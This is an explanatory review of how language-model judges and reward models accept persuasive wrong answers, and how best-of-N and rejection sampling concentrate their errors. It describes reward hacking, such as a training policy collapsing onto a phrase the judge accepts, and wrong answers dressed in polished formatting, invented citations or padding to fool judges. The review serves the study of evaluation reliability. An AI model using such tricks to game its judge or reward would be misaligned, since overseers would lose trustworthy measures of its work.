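# How language-model judges and generative verifiers accept persuasive wrong answers

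## What model judges are and how their verdicts select answers

A language-model judge is a language model that scores, compares, accepts or rejects answers, usually ones written by another language model (the generator). Developers use judges because marking by hand is slow and expensive, and many questions have no answer key that a simple program could match against. Judges sometimes accept wrong answers, and how the answer looks can be part of the reason.

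*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) includes an example in which OpenAI's GPT-4 compared two answers to a short maths question. The question asked how many integers satisfy |x + 5| < 10, and the correct answer is 19, the integers from −14 to 4. One answer gave 19 in a single line, with no working. The other split the problem into two cases, solved both correctly and found the right range of integers, but miscounted them as 20. GPT-4 had been instructed to solve the question itself before comparing the answers. It copied the longer answer's working, including the miscount, and declared that answer correct. When the researchers gave GPT-4 the question without the two answers, it got 19. The judge could therefore solve the problem, and seeing a complete, tidy but wrong solution seems to have been enough to mislead it.

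The weakness persists in models much newer than GPT-4. In *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 picked the wrong answer in 106 of 500 pairs where the wrong answer included invented academic citations.

Model judges predate the 2023 study. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) collected 8,500 school maths problems, sampled 100 solutions to each training problem from a generator, and labelled each solution by whether its final answer was right. They then trained a second model, the verifier, to predict the label. At test time they sampled 100 solutions per problem and returned the one the verifier scored highest, which helped about as much as making the generator 30 times larger. A verifier much smaller than the generator still worked well, and the researchers suspected that it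 often relied on fairly coarse cues instead of checking solutions thoroughly. Zheng and colleagues prompted GPT-4 to judge chatbot answers without training it for the task. Its verdicts matched human votes more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. That figure measures agreement with people's preferences, so it doesn't show how often the judge picks the correct answer to a maths question.

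In 2026, model judges mark benchmarks, monitor deployed systems and supply rewards for training. *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* (November 2026) marks short answers by majority vote among Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Terra and Gemini-3.6 Flash. It first removes the preliminary reasoning from each response so that a long trace doesn't overshadow the answer. But according to *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026), most pipelines either treat a judge's output as the truth or correct it with rules of thumb.

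### What the different judges take in and put out

Cobbe and colleagues' judge was a scalar reward model, which takes a question and one answer and outputs a single number, with no written reasoning. For maths, training usually pushes the number towards 1 on correct solutions and towards 0 on wrong ones, so the number serves as an estimated probability of correctness. Other reward models use different scales, and benchmarks for them tend to check only whether the better of two answers gets the higher number.

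A prompted grader is a general-purpose model with marking instructions. Zheng and colleagues' version takes a question and an answer and returns a short explanation and a rating from 1 to 10. Their pairwise judge takes two answers and returns "A", "B" or a tie. Comparisons change less than ratings when the judge model changes, but the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of answers, and the verdict can depend on which answer comes first. Given two similar answers, GPT-4 reached the same verdict after a swap only 65% of the time, so the researchers ran each comparison in both orders and counted a win only if the two runs agreed. A tie can also mean either two right answers or two wrong ones, a limitation that matters more for correctness.

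Process reward models score each step of a solution. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, trained one on 800,000 human labels of individual steps. It estimates the probability that each step is correct, and the product of these probabilities is the solution's score. Ten steps at 0.98 each give a score of 0.82; if one of them drops to 0.2, the score falls to 0.17. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes these models as a central part of test-time scaling, which means using more computation on each question to get better answers. They are still learned models, and *VeriGate* (2026) warns that they can be biased, badly calibrated or open to gaming.

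A generative verifier writes out a chain of reasoning about a solution before giving a verdict. *Generative Verifiers* (Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues, 2024) defines the score as the probability of the word "Yes" at the end of that reasoning, averaged over 32 separately written chains. In one example, a man cancels a $60 cable package and takes Netflix at $10 and two other services that normally cost $10 each, with 20% off for the bundle. The solution missed the word "each", so it priced the bundle at $8 instead of $16 and calculated a saving of $42 instead of $34. A scalar reward model gave this solution a score of 0.999, while the generative verifier gave it 0.0015.

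The researchers chose that example to show their method at its best, and written reasoning did not help GPT-4 in the case of the 19 integers. The categories also overlap. In that case, GPT-4 was a prompted judge, a pairwise judge and a generative verifier at once.

### Judging with and without a reference answer

Any of these judges can work with a known correct answer (reference-based judging) or without one (reference-free judging). In *VerifyBench*, Yan, Jiang and colleagues (2025) write a reference-free judge as a function R(q, r) of the question q and the response r, and a reference-based judge as R(q, g, r), where g is the correct answer. A judge given g only has to decide whether the answer in r matches g.

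Without a reference answer, a judge needs another standard for correctness. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Competence, Not Accuracy*, model such a judge as a hidden solver that works out its own answer and accepts the candidate if the two agree. If the question has k possible answers and the judge solves it with probability c, it accepts a correct candidate with probability c. If its mistakes are spread evenly over the wrong answers, it accepts a wrong candidate with probability (1 − c)/(k − 1). On a four-option question with c = 0.7, the judge accepts 70% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones. At c = 0.25, the rate for random guessing, both figures are 25% and the verdict carries no information, so in this model a judge must solve questions better than chance for its verdicts to be useful.

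Checking an answer is sometimes easier than solving the question, for instance when the answer has the wrong units or fails at a boundary case, but Chen and colleagues exclude such shortcuts from the model's scope. The model also assumes that the judge's own solution does not depend on the candidate's, which is a more serious limitation for persuasive errors. GPT-4 broke that assumption when it copied the miscount, so its ability to solve the question did not protect it from the error.

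Experiments show that model judges are generally more accurate when they have a reference answer. *VerifyBench* pairs each of 1,000 questions with one correct and one wrong response. Alibaba's Qwen3-32B marked 95.8% of the responses correctly with the reference answer and 78.9% without it. Removing the reference lowered accuracy by between 5.6 and 19 points for eleven of the twelve models in this comparison. Zheng and colleagues had earlier found the same effect in a test of ten maths questions, in which GPT-4 saw each pair of answers in both orders. It accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials under the default prompt, 6 of 20 when told to solve the question first, and 3 of 20 with a reference.

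A reference answer helps most when there is only one right answer. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) reports balanced accuracy, the average of the share of correct answers accepted and the share of wrong answers rejected. On short factual questions, it was 0.919 for a judge with the reference and 0.645 for a judge with neither the reference nor the source text. Part of that gain arises because a correct answer simply repeats the reference. On article summaries, where many different sentences are acceptable, a judge given only a reference summary scored 0.552, no better than the 0.565 of a judge given neither the reference nor the article. Judges also do not always defer to the reference. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) examines failures in which a judge's own knowledge interferes with the comparison.

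### True and false acceptance

Overall accuracy hides which way a judge errs, so it is better to count the two kinds of mistake separately. Take an invented judge that marks 1,000 answers:

| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 540 | 60 | 600 |
| Wrong answers | 80 | 320 | 400 |

The true acceptance rate is the share of correct answers that the judge accepts, here 540 of 600, or 90%. The false acceptance rate is the share of wrong answers that it accepts, here 80 of 400, or 20%. Most papers call these the true positive rate and the false positive rate. If a judge outputs a numerical score, both rates depend on the cut-off for acceptance, and a stricter cut-off never raises either rate.

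In the table, 80 of the 620 accepted answers are wrong, about 13%. This share is different from both rates, and it also depends on how many of the generator's answers are correct. If only 100 of the 1,000 answers had been correct, the same judge would have accepted 90 correct answers and 180 wrong ones, so two-thirds of the accepted answers would have been wrong.

Judges differ in which kind of error they make more often. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, cites a language-model judge that accepted 33.6% of wrong answers to competition maths problems and rejected 16.2% of correct ones. It also cites a reward model that accepted 2.0% of wrong answers and rejected 39.2% of correct ones. The wrong answers in the second test were artificial corruptions, so the 2.0% may understate how often the model would accept real wrong answers.

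### What happens to the verdict

In best-of-N, the system samples N answers to a question and keeps the one the judge scores highest. Only the ranking matters, so the system returns an answer even when the judge gives all of them low scores.

Rejection sampling uses a cut-off instead, sampling answers until the judge accepts one. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, study a batch version. They draw 64 answers per problem, keep those that a generative verifier marks "Correct", and measure what fraction of the kept answers are actually correct. If the verifier rejects all 64, they use the unfiltered set. Judges can also filter things other than answers. Chen and colleagues study judges that decide whether to keep an edit to an agent's written instructions.

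The third use is as a reward in training, where the generator becomes the policy, the model whose behaviour training adjusts. A common method, Group Relative Policy Optimization, samples a group of answers to one question, gives each a reward of 1 or 0, and computes for each

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation.

Training then makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If the judge accepts one answer in four, that answer gets an advantage of about 1.7 and the other three get about −0.6 each, whether or not the accepted answer is right. *Crossing the Reward Bridge* (2025) used reference-based generative verifiers for this kind of training beyond the usual maths and code, and Gupta and Joshi describe a continuing spread into medicine, science and open-ended writing. Unlike best-of-N and rejection sampling, training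 on a judge's verdicts changes the generator and therefore its later answers.

### Four kinds of wrong answer that get past a judge

Natural errors are the mistakes a generator makes when no judge has influenced its output. To measure them, Zhou and colleagues had 15 models answer 4,444 problems in maths, general knowledge and reasoning. They then gave judges a sample of the answers, with equal numbers of right and wrong ones where possible.

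An error favoured by selection may contain the same text as any other error, but it reaches the user because a judge rated it above the alternatives. Lightman and colleagues searched their generator's samples for "convincing wrong-answer" solutions, which their best process reward model rated highly although the final answer was wrong, and sent these to human labellers as the most informative cases. Cobbe and colleagues found that accuracy stopped rising at around 400 samples per problem and then fell, which they attributed to the search finding wrong solutions that the judge rated highly.

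Outputs learned in training are those the policy produces because the judge rewarded them, and they need not look like answers. Gupta and Joshi describe a training run in which 94% of the policy's outputs became the words "Thought Process:", an opening phrase that the judge tended to accept but no human marker would find persuasive.

Text written to deceive comes from a person or from a model instructed to mislead. Yin and colleagues had a language model make wrong answers look polished and correct ones look plain. In one pair, George has 200 bananas and 45% more pears than bananas, and the question is how many fruits he has. The correct answer, 490, appears in plain text. The wrong answer, 290, includes only 90 pears, which is 45% of 200, instead of 290. It is presented with numbered headings, typeset equations and a boxed result. Claude Opus 4.6 chose the correct answer in 97.6% of pairs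 of this type.

Evidence about one of these kinds does not necessarily apply to another. A trick that fools a judge proves that a weakness exists, but an ordinary generator might almost never write the text that triggers it. A low false acceptance rate on natural errors is only weak evidence that the judge will reject wrong answers from a policy that gets many thousands of attempts. A policy can learn to exploit a judge's systematic errors, though not its random ones, because a systematic error recurs whenever an answer has a particular property, such as a phrase or a format, and the policy can learn to supply that property. Gupta and Joshi note that almost every published error rate comes from a fixed set of outputs, and such tests may understate how often a policy in training finds wrong answers that its judge accepts. Their survey found no study that had measured this difference directly.

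## How choosing the best-scored answer concentrates a judge's mistakes

The way a system picks answers affects how many of the chosen ones are wrong, as do the judge's error rates and the generator's success rate.

### The share of accepted answers that are correct

Let p be the generator's success rate on a question, T the judge's true acceptance rate and F its false acceptance rate. A sampled answer is correct and gets accepted with probability p·T. It is wrong and gets accepted anyway with probability (1 − p)·F. The share of accepted answers that are correct is therefore

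p·T / (p·T + (1 − p)·F).

Statisticians call this share the judge's precision. For a judge with T = 0.9 and F = 0.1, precision is 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.08), or about 69%, if the generator succeeds on one attempt in five (p = 0.2). If the generator succeeds on one attempt in fifty (p = 0.02), precision is 0.018 / (0.018 + 0.098), or about 16%, so roughly five out of six accepted answers are wrong.

Before the judge evaluates an answer, the odds that it is correct are p to 1 − p. Acceptance multiplies those odds by T/F, which is 9 for this judge. Odds of 1 to 4 become 9 to 4, but odds of 1 to 49 become only 9 to 49. To reach 90% precision at p = 0.02, the judge would need a T/F of 441. With T = 0.9, it could accept no more than about one in 490 wrong answers.

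These invented rates are not especially pessimistic. *SLMJURY* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested 16 judges with up to 14 billion parameters on 64,824 answers each. The best judge agreed with the answer key 89.55% of the time, even though the judges could see a reference answer. But precision depends on the ratio of T to F, which overall accuracy does not show.

Where studies do report the two rates, prompted language models mostly err by accepting. Gupta and Joshi reach this conclusion in their survey, and they add that when several judges disagree about an answer, the answer is usually wrong. There are exceptions. Rule-based checkers, which are programs that compare the final answer with a key, mostly err by rejecting correct answers in unexpected formats. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, one such checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong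 ones. AceMath-7B-RM, the reward model with the 2.0% false acceptance rate, also leans towards rejecting. Putting the survey's figures for two of these judges into the formula gives:

| Judge | T | F | Precision at p = 0.2 | Precision at p = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 90% | 10% | 69% | 16% |
| Language-model judge on MATH-500 | 83.8% | 33.6% | 38% | 5% |
| AceMath-7B-RM | 60.8% | 2.0% | 88% | 38% |

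AceMath-7B-RM rejects well over a third of correct answers but still has by far the best precision. The system must draw another sample after it rejects a correct answer, but it stops searching once it accepts a wrong one. The 2.0% figure comes from artificially corrupted solutions, so its row in the table probably overstates the model's performance.

For the same reason, a single summary score such as Youden's index, T − F, can mislead. Judges with T and F of 0.81 and 0.01, 0.9 and 0.1, and 0.99 and 0.19 all have an index of 0.8, but at p = 0.02 their precision is 62%, 16% and 10%. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues, 2025) uses the index together with the generator's success rate and the share of answers accepted to express how far rejection sampling falls short of a perfect judge.

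### Why more rejection sampling does not help

In rejection sampling, earlier rejections don't affect the next answer, so on a given question the accepted answer has the same chance of being correct whether it was the first sampled or the hundredth. More attempts only make it more likely that the system returns an answer.

The average number of attempts is 1 / (p·T + (1 − p)·F). For the judge with T = 0.9 and F = 0.1, that is 3.8 attempts at p = 0.2 and 8.6 at p = 0.02. A perfect judge would need 50 attempts at p = 0.02. The imperfect judge needs fewer attempts mainly because it accepts a wrong answer before a correct one appears.

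According to *VerifiAgent* (2025), a theoretical analysis in *Inference Scaling fLaws* (Stroebl et al., 2024) shows that resampling against an imperfect verifier brings diminishing returns, especially when its errors are mostly false acceptances.

A system whose judge gives numerical scores has another option, which is to raise the cut-off. That lowers both T and F, and the effect on precision depends on which falls faster. Plotting T against F for every possible cut-off gives the judge's ROC curve (short for receiver operating characteristic). Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ROC-n-reroll*, prove that the accuracy of rejection sampling with ever stricter cut-offs depends on the slope of this curve at its strict end, where both rates approach zero. If the slope there is s, accuracy approaches

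s·p / (s·p + 1 − p),

which is the precision formula with s in place of T/F. A judge whose slope is 9 can never do better than 69% at p = 0.2, however much computation the system spends. If some correct answers outscore every wrong one, a strict enough cut-off gives 100% accuracy at a finite cost.

Best-of-N approaches the same limit as N grows. If a judge gives marks out of ten, a large enough pool of samples contains several answers with full marks, and best-of-N picks one of them at random. Its accuracy then equals the judge's precision at a cut-off of ten, and extra samples no longer change it.

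Dorner and colleagues also show that tests with few samples reveal little about this limit. At N = 2, the accuracy of best-of-N is p² + 2p(1 − p)·A, where A is the probability that the judge scores a random correct answer above a random wrong one. A is an average over the whole ROC curve, whereas the limit depends only on the curve's strict end. Two judges can therefore give nearly the same accuracy up to any chosen N, even if accuracy approaches 0% with one and 100% with the other as N grows further.

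In their experiments, the judges were generative verifiers that scored answers from 0 to 10, averaged over five attempts. On GSM8K, Cobbe and colleagues' set of school maths problems, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-32B were equally good judges when the system drew few samples from Qwen3-1.7B, but a clear gap opened between them as it drew more. For a few individual questions, the researchers estimated each judge's curve from 1,000 sampled answers per question and used it to predict the accuracy of both selection methods closely. The mathematics therefore seems to describe real judges well, but using it requires knowing how accurate the judge is at its very highest scores. Few answers score that high, so measuring the curve there takes many labelled samples.

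### Answers found only after many attempts

The length of the search is informative about the accepted answer only when we compare different questions, because a long search suggests that the question is hard for the generator.

Suppose the judge accepts 90% of correct answers (T = 0.9) and 10% of wrong ones (F = 0.1), and the generator is right 50% of the time on the easier half of the questions and 2% of the time on the harder half. Among answers accepted at the first attempt, 24% are wrong. Among those first accepted at the eighth attempt, 79% are wrong. By then the judge has already accepted an answer to most of the easy questions, so most of the remaining questions are hard, and most of the answers it accepts on those are wrong.

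Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this in *Mining or Synthesis?* and call it false positive amplification. They assume that the judge accepts every correct answer, that F is the same for all questions, and that every success rate is equally likely before any sampling. If the judge accepts exactly one of N attempts, the expected chance that this acceptance is false rises as N increases and approaches 100%. Treating F as constant is a simplification, and F also tends to rise with the strength of the generator, for reasons a later section covers.

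The researchers then tested the prediction with human markers. Qwen3-8B wrote up to eight solutions to each maths problem, and a program passed those whose final answer matched a key. The researchers grouped the problems by how many attempts it took to get both a solution that passed and one that failed. Three people with PhDs in maths re-marked 100 passing solutions from each group, without knowing which group each came from.

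| Attempts needed | Wrong, according to the PhDs | Wrong, according to DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Wrong, according to Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 28% | 11.8% | 6.7% |
| 3–4 | 35% | 18.4% | 9.5% |
| 5–8 | 49% | 24.4% | 12.6% |

With 100 solutions per group, the rise from 28% to 35% could be chance, but the rise from 28% to 49% is about three standard errors. The checker was a program with an answer key, so the final answers of the solutions that passed matched the key. Their faults were presumably mostly lucky guesses and bad reasoning. A judge without a key could also accept wrong final answers.

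The two language models each re-marked 1,000 solutions per group. They found the same trend but at most about half as many faults as the PhDs did. Rao and colleagues conclude that model judges underestimate the problem, which fits the survey's finding that such judges err by accepting wrong answers.

### What best-of-N does with one bad blind spot

In best-of-N, what matters is whether any wrong answer in the pool scores above all the correct ones.

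Suppose half of the generator's answers are wrong, and the judge scores one in twenty of those wrong answers above every correct answer and the rest below every correct answer. A single sample then has a 2.5% chance of being a high-scoring mistake, so a pool of N samples has a 1 − 0.975^N chance of containing at least one. Whenever the pool contains one, best-of-N returns a mistake.

| N | Pool contains a correct answer | Pool contains a high-scoring mistake | Best-of-N returns a correct answer |
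|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 2.5% | 50% |
| 4 | 94% | 10% | 85% |
| 16 | over 99.9% | 33% | 67% |
| 64 | over 99.9% | 80% | 20% |

Accuracy peaks at about 86% with five samples and then falls. At N = 64, the pool contains 32 correct answers on average, but the system still returns a wrong one four times in five. The judge is good by the usual measure, since it prefers the correct answer 95% of the time when given one correct and one wrong answer. A benchmark made of such pairs would therefore not reveal the problem.

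Selecting harder for a judge's score eventually lowers the true quality of the chosen answers, an effect called overoptimization. Cobbe and colleagues saw this kind of decline in their 2021 experiment, and Gao, Schulman and Hilton studied it in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022).

Dorner and colleagues show that when answers are simply right or wrong, a larger N never lowers the accuracy of best-of-N if the judge's ROC curve is concave, meaning that T/F never improves as the cut-off gets looser. The curve for the judge in the example is not concave, because its very highest scores go only to wrong answers.

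### Random noise and systematic error

Gupta and Joshi define a random error as one that depends only on whether the answer is correct, whereas a systematic error also depends on something else about the question or answer. The precision formula gives the same result for both. If F is 0.1, a single round of judging has the same precision whether every wrong answer has a 10% chance of being accepted or one particular tenth of wrong answers is always accepted.

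A second round of judging helps only to the extent that the judge's errors are not systematic. Suppose the system returns only answers that the judge with T = 0.9 and F = 0.1 accepts twice. If the errors are random and independent, T becomes 0.81 and F becomes 0.01, and precision at p = 0.02 rises from 16% to 62%. If they are systematic, the same answers are accepted both times and precision stays at 16%. Averaging several scores from one judge therefore removes some noise but not the systematic errors those scores share, and votes from related judges can have the same weakness.

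Random noise still harms best-of-N selection, because the highest score in a large pool is partly luck. But if the noise is equally large for correct and wrong answers, both benefit equally from luck, and the correct answers keep the advantage of their higher average score. That advantage can disappear when the scores of wrong answers vary more.

### Tail competition

*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) turns this observation into a theory. If each answer is correct with probability p, a pool of n answers contains about n·p correct ones and n·(1 − p) wrong ones. Best-of-N succeeds if the highest score among the correct answers beats the highest score among the wrong ones. As n grows, both maxima move into the upper tails of their distributions, so the group with the heavier upper tail eventually supplies the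 top-scored answer, regardless of the groups' average scores.

Two facts about a judge then determine how accuracy changes with n. Going from one sample to two helps if a random correct answer beats a random wrong one more than half the time. The behaviour at very large n depends on the tails. Together they give four phases:

| Correct answer usually wins a single comparison | Heavier upper tail | Accuracy as n grows |
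|---|---|---|
| Yes | Correct answers | Rises towards 100% |
| No | Correct answers | Falls, then rises towards 100% |
| Yes | Wrong answers | Rises, then falls towards 0% |
| No | Wrong answers | Falls towards 0% |

If both groups have bell-shaped (Gaussian) scores, the conditions become simple. Let μc and μw be the mean scores of correct and wrong answers, and σc and σw their standard deviations. Best-of-N improves without limit if σc is larger than σw, or if the two are equal and μc is larger than μw. It rises and then falls if μc is larger than μw but σw is larger than σc. The wrong answers catch up at roughly

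n* = exp( (μc − μw)² / (2(σw − σc)²) ).

The value of n* is very sensitive to the difference in spread. With a gap of 1 between the means and σc = 1, n* is about 7 when σw = 1.5 and about 3,000 when σw = 1.25. The two maxima cross at roughly n*, but the best n may be somewhat different.

Even in the favourable case, accuracy improves slowly as the number of answers, n, grows. A perfect selector fails only if none of the n answers is correct, and the probability of that shrinks exponentially with n. With Gaussian scores, an imperfect judge's failure rate shrinks far more slowly.

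In this Gaussian model, accuracy ends at 0% or 100% unless the two score distributions are identical, whereas the limits that Dorner and colleagues derive can lie anywhere in between. The results are consistent because T/F goes to either zero or infinity far out in the tails of two different Gaussians. Scores out of ten have no such tail, so accuracy is more likely to level off between the two extremes.

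Yano and colleagues used six scalar reward models to score answers to maths and programming problems, with 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 problem-generator pairs. In about 71% of cases, correct answers had a higher mean score but wrong answers had a larger variance. Under the Gaussian theory, this predicts that best-of-N accuracy will eventually decline as N grows. The 71% figure probably overstates the danger. On GSM8K, all six reward models' scores for wrong answers had a longer tail below the average than above it, so some of the extra variance came from answers with very low scores, which best-of-N never selects.

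The averages over all problems kept rising too. With a reward model from the Allen Institute for AI, accuracy went from 31.5% at n = 32 to 34.3% at n = 8,192. But on the problems that showed this kind of decline, it fell from 19.0% to 5.7% over the same range. A developer who looked only at the overall curve would see accuracy improve with more sampling and miss the problems where it got worse.

#### The test for oversampling

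The same theory provides a way to decide when to stop sampling without knowing which answers are correct. After at least 32 samples, the system fits two overlapping bell curves to the scores and assumes the higher-scoring curve represents the correct answers. If the lower-scoring curve is wider, the system estimates n* and stops once it has drawn that many samples.

With the Allen Institute's reward model and a budget of 8,192 samples, the test raised accuracy on the declining problems from 5.7% to 11.6% and overall accuracy from 34.3% to 35.0%, while saving 32% of the computation. With three other reward models, it saved between 21% and 28% and hardly changed overall accuracy. The saved computation alone makes the test worthwhile, but the test recovers only part of the lost accuracy, since stopping at 32 samples would have given 19.0% on the declining problems.

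The test's weak point is its assumption that the higher-scoring group is the correct one. In 11% of cases, wrong answers had the higher mean. If a generator often makes the same persuasive mistake, the test can label those wrong answers as correct, and the scores would not reveal the error.

All six judges in these experiments were scalar reward models. Prompted judges and generative verifiers usually give coarser scores with many ties, so the results may not carry over to them directly.

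### Cut-offs set before selection

A developer might try to avoid this problem by measuring the error directly. The usual procedure is to label a sample of answers, choose a cut-off score that keeps the error among accepted answers below a target, and accept only answers that score above it. *Certified by Abstention* (Balaji, 2026) tested what happens when the cut-off is then applied to answers chosen by best-of-N.

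The experiment used GSM8K problems and two small generators, Qwen3.5-4B and Qwen3-4B. The main scores came from two simple classifiers that predict whether an answer is correct. The confidence classifier uses the probabilities the generator gave its own words, and the probe uses the generator's internal activations. The system selects on these scores as it would on a language-model judge's, although neither classifier is such a judge. The procedure was meant to keep the error rate below the generator's usual rate, about 16% for Qwen3.5-4B and 10% for Qwen3-4B, in at least 90% of runs.

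The error among accepted answers rose with n in three of the four combinations:

| Generator and score | Error divided by target, n = 1 | Error divided by target, n = 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, probe | 0.87 | 1.52 |
| Qwen3-4B, confidence | 0.78 | 1.12 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, confidence | 0.92 | 1.25 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, probe | 0.70 | 0.69 |

For the probe on Qwen3-4B, that is an increase from roughly 9% wrong to roughly 15%. These figures rest on limited data because the procedure certified a cut-off in only 3% to 14% of the 1,000 runs. In the other runs it abstained, accepting nothing.

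Abstention also hid the failure, because a run that accepts nothing can't exceed the target. At most 5.6% of all runs exceeded it, which is within the 10% allowance, so someone checking only that percentage would conclude that the cut-offs were safe.

Selection-conditional calibration corrects this. The developer chooses the labelled answers by the same best-of-N rule that the deployed system will use, so that the cut-off is based on the kind of answers it will be applied to. This restores the guarantee at every n, but at n = 32, the average share of answers accepted fell to 0.5% or less in three of the four combinations.

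Small samples explain part of this collapse. Under Balaji's original procedure, certifying an error rate of 10% takes at least 51 accepted answers with no mistakes, and the calibration sets contained only 74 and 122 problems. More labels would help, but a cut-off can't certify answers if the score doesn't separate right ones from wrong ones. The exception was the probe on Qwen3.5-4B, where the share accepted rose from 9% to 22%. Best-of-32 had cut that generator's error to 12%, below the 16% target, so the answers were easier to certify.

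## Length, polish, confidence and claimed authority

Selection concentrates a judge's systematic errors, so it matters which properties of an answer cause them and how strongly. In *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) distinguish these errors from ordinary mistakes. A judge makes what they call a judgment error when it fails to spot a false statement, as in their example of an answer that gives the square root of 36 as 7, claiming that 7 times 7 is 36. A judgment bias is a change in the verdict caused by something irrelevant to the task, such as length or tone, while the answer's quality stays the same.

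To measure a bias, researchers try to make two versions of an answer that differ in only one feature. This is hard because a longer answer usually contains more information and a hedged answer commits to less. Many tests also compare two correct answers, so they measure which one a judge prefers but provide little evidence of how often it accepts a wrong answer.

### Length

Zheng and colleagues reported in 2023 that model judges favour long answers. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (Borisov, Gröger and colleagues, 2026) reviews later work on this bias. Dubois et al. (2024) corrected for length in AlpacaEval, a benchmark that ranks chatbots by how often a model judge prefers their answers. They fitted a statistical model of the judge's preferences that included a term for length, then removed that term, and the new rankings agreed better with human votes. This correction improves the rankings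 but does not change the judge's individual verdicts. The review also describes an experiment by Chiang and Lee (2024) on questions whose answers are already in the prompt. Their GPT-4 judges tended to prefer the longer answer even when it was wrong and the shorter one was right.

*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) uses two sets of pairs to distinguish a preference for length from a preference for completeness. In the 50 expansion pairs, a model expanded a short answer without adding new facts, raising the average length from 64 words to 178. A judge indifferent to padding should call these pairs ties. In the 25 truncation pairs, one answer was thorough and the other was the same text cut to about 40% of its length, so the longer answer was better. The length score below is the share of expansion pairs in which the judge chose the longer answer, minus the share in which it chose the shorter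 one.

| Judge | Length score, basic prompt | Length score, combined prompt | Chose the complete answer over the truncated one (basic prompt) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.44 | +0.56 | 88% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.32 | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.36 | 100% |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.28 | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.14 | 100% |

With the basic prompt, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 didn't reward padding but still chose the complete answers, so they must have responded to the content. The other three judges' results are harder to interpret, because a judge that always picked the longer answer would also score highly on both tests. Claude's −0.12 is a net difference of six pairs and could be chance. In 16 of the 50 expansion pairs, the "expanded" answer was shorter than the original, and Soumik scored those pairs by actual length.

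The combined prompt, one of several attempts to reduce bias, asks the judge to score five criteria and reason step by step, and it runs each comparison in both orders. It strengthened the preference for longer answers in four of the five judges, and no method that Soumik tried reduced that preference in every judge. The criteria include completeness and depth, which might explain part of the rise, but step-by-step reasoning alone raised GPT-4o's preference for longer answers from −0.04 to +0.26.

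The same combined prompt raised agreement with human votes on Zheng and colleagues' chatbot questions from 58.0% to 69.5% for Claude and from 63.5% to 71.0% for Gemini Flash. A developer who chose a prompt by its agreement with human votes could therefore end up with a judge with a stronger bias toward padded answers.

More capable judges seem to be less susceptible to padding. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) tested judges with a fixed, harmless padding string and measured a bias of 0.547 for the small Qwen3-1.7B and about 0.13 for MiniMax's much stronger models. The test covered one dataset and a handful of judges, so it is weak evidence about what causes the difference.

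#### Reward models that prefer short wrong answers

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five scalar reward models on pairs of correct and wrong answers, which none of those padding tests did. They had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct attempt each GSM8K problem 100 times, then picked one correct and one wrong solution. The correct solutions averaged 171 words and the wrong ones 184. The same model then expanded the correct solutions to an average of 477 words. The wrong solutions contained the model's own errors, not planted ones, and stayed unchanged. The table gives the share of problems on which the correct solution scored higher.

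| Reward model | Short correct solution | Long correct solution | Long correct solution, after length correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 46.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 75.9% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 81.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 75.5% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 69.8% |

DeBERTa, the oldest of the five, couldn't distinguish correct solutions from wrong ones when the lengths were similar. Its 83.7% reflects only that the correct solution was now the long one, and a long wrong solution would presumably have benefited in the same way. The four newer models favor short solutions. AllenAI-Llama-8B preferred the wrong solution on 19% of problems when the correct one was short and on 44% when the correct one was long. The newer models' developers had chosen training data to remove the bias toward length, and Fein and colleagues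 conclude that they overcorrected.

Any mistakes that the rewriting introduced into the longer solutions would justify some of that drop, but the effect of the length correction suggests that most of it was unjustified.

The correction works on the activation vector, the list of numbers inside the reward model from which it computes its final score. Fein and colleagues average these vectors over long correct solutions and over short correct solutions to the same questions. The difference between the two averages, scaled to length 1, is a direction p that represents verbosity. For a new answer with vector h, they calculate

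h′ = h − (p·h)p

and let the model score h′ instead. This removes the part of h that lies along p. If p = (0.6, 0.8) and h = (5, 10), then p·h = 11 and h′ = (−1.6, 1.2), which has nothing left in the direction of p.

Removing that one direction restored most of the lost accuracy in three of the four newer models, although the change for Skywork-Llama-8B was not statistically significant. It also returned DeBERTa to roughly chance accuracy, which is what a model that can't judge the answers should score. Average accuracy on RewardBench2, a general test of reward models, fell slightly, from 70.1% to 69.3%.

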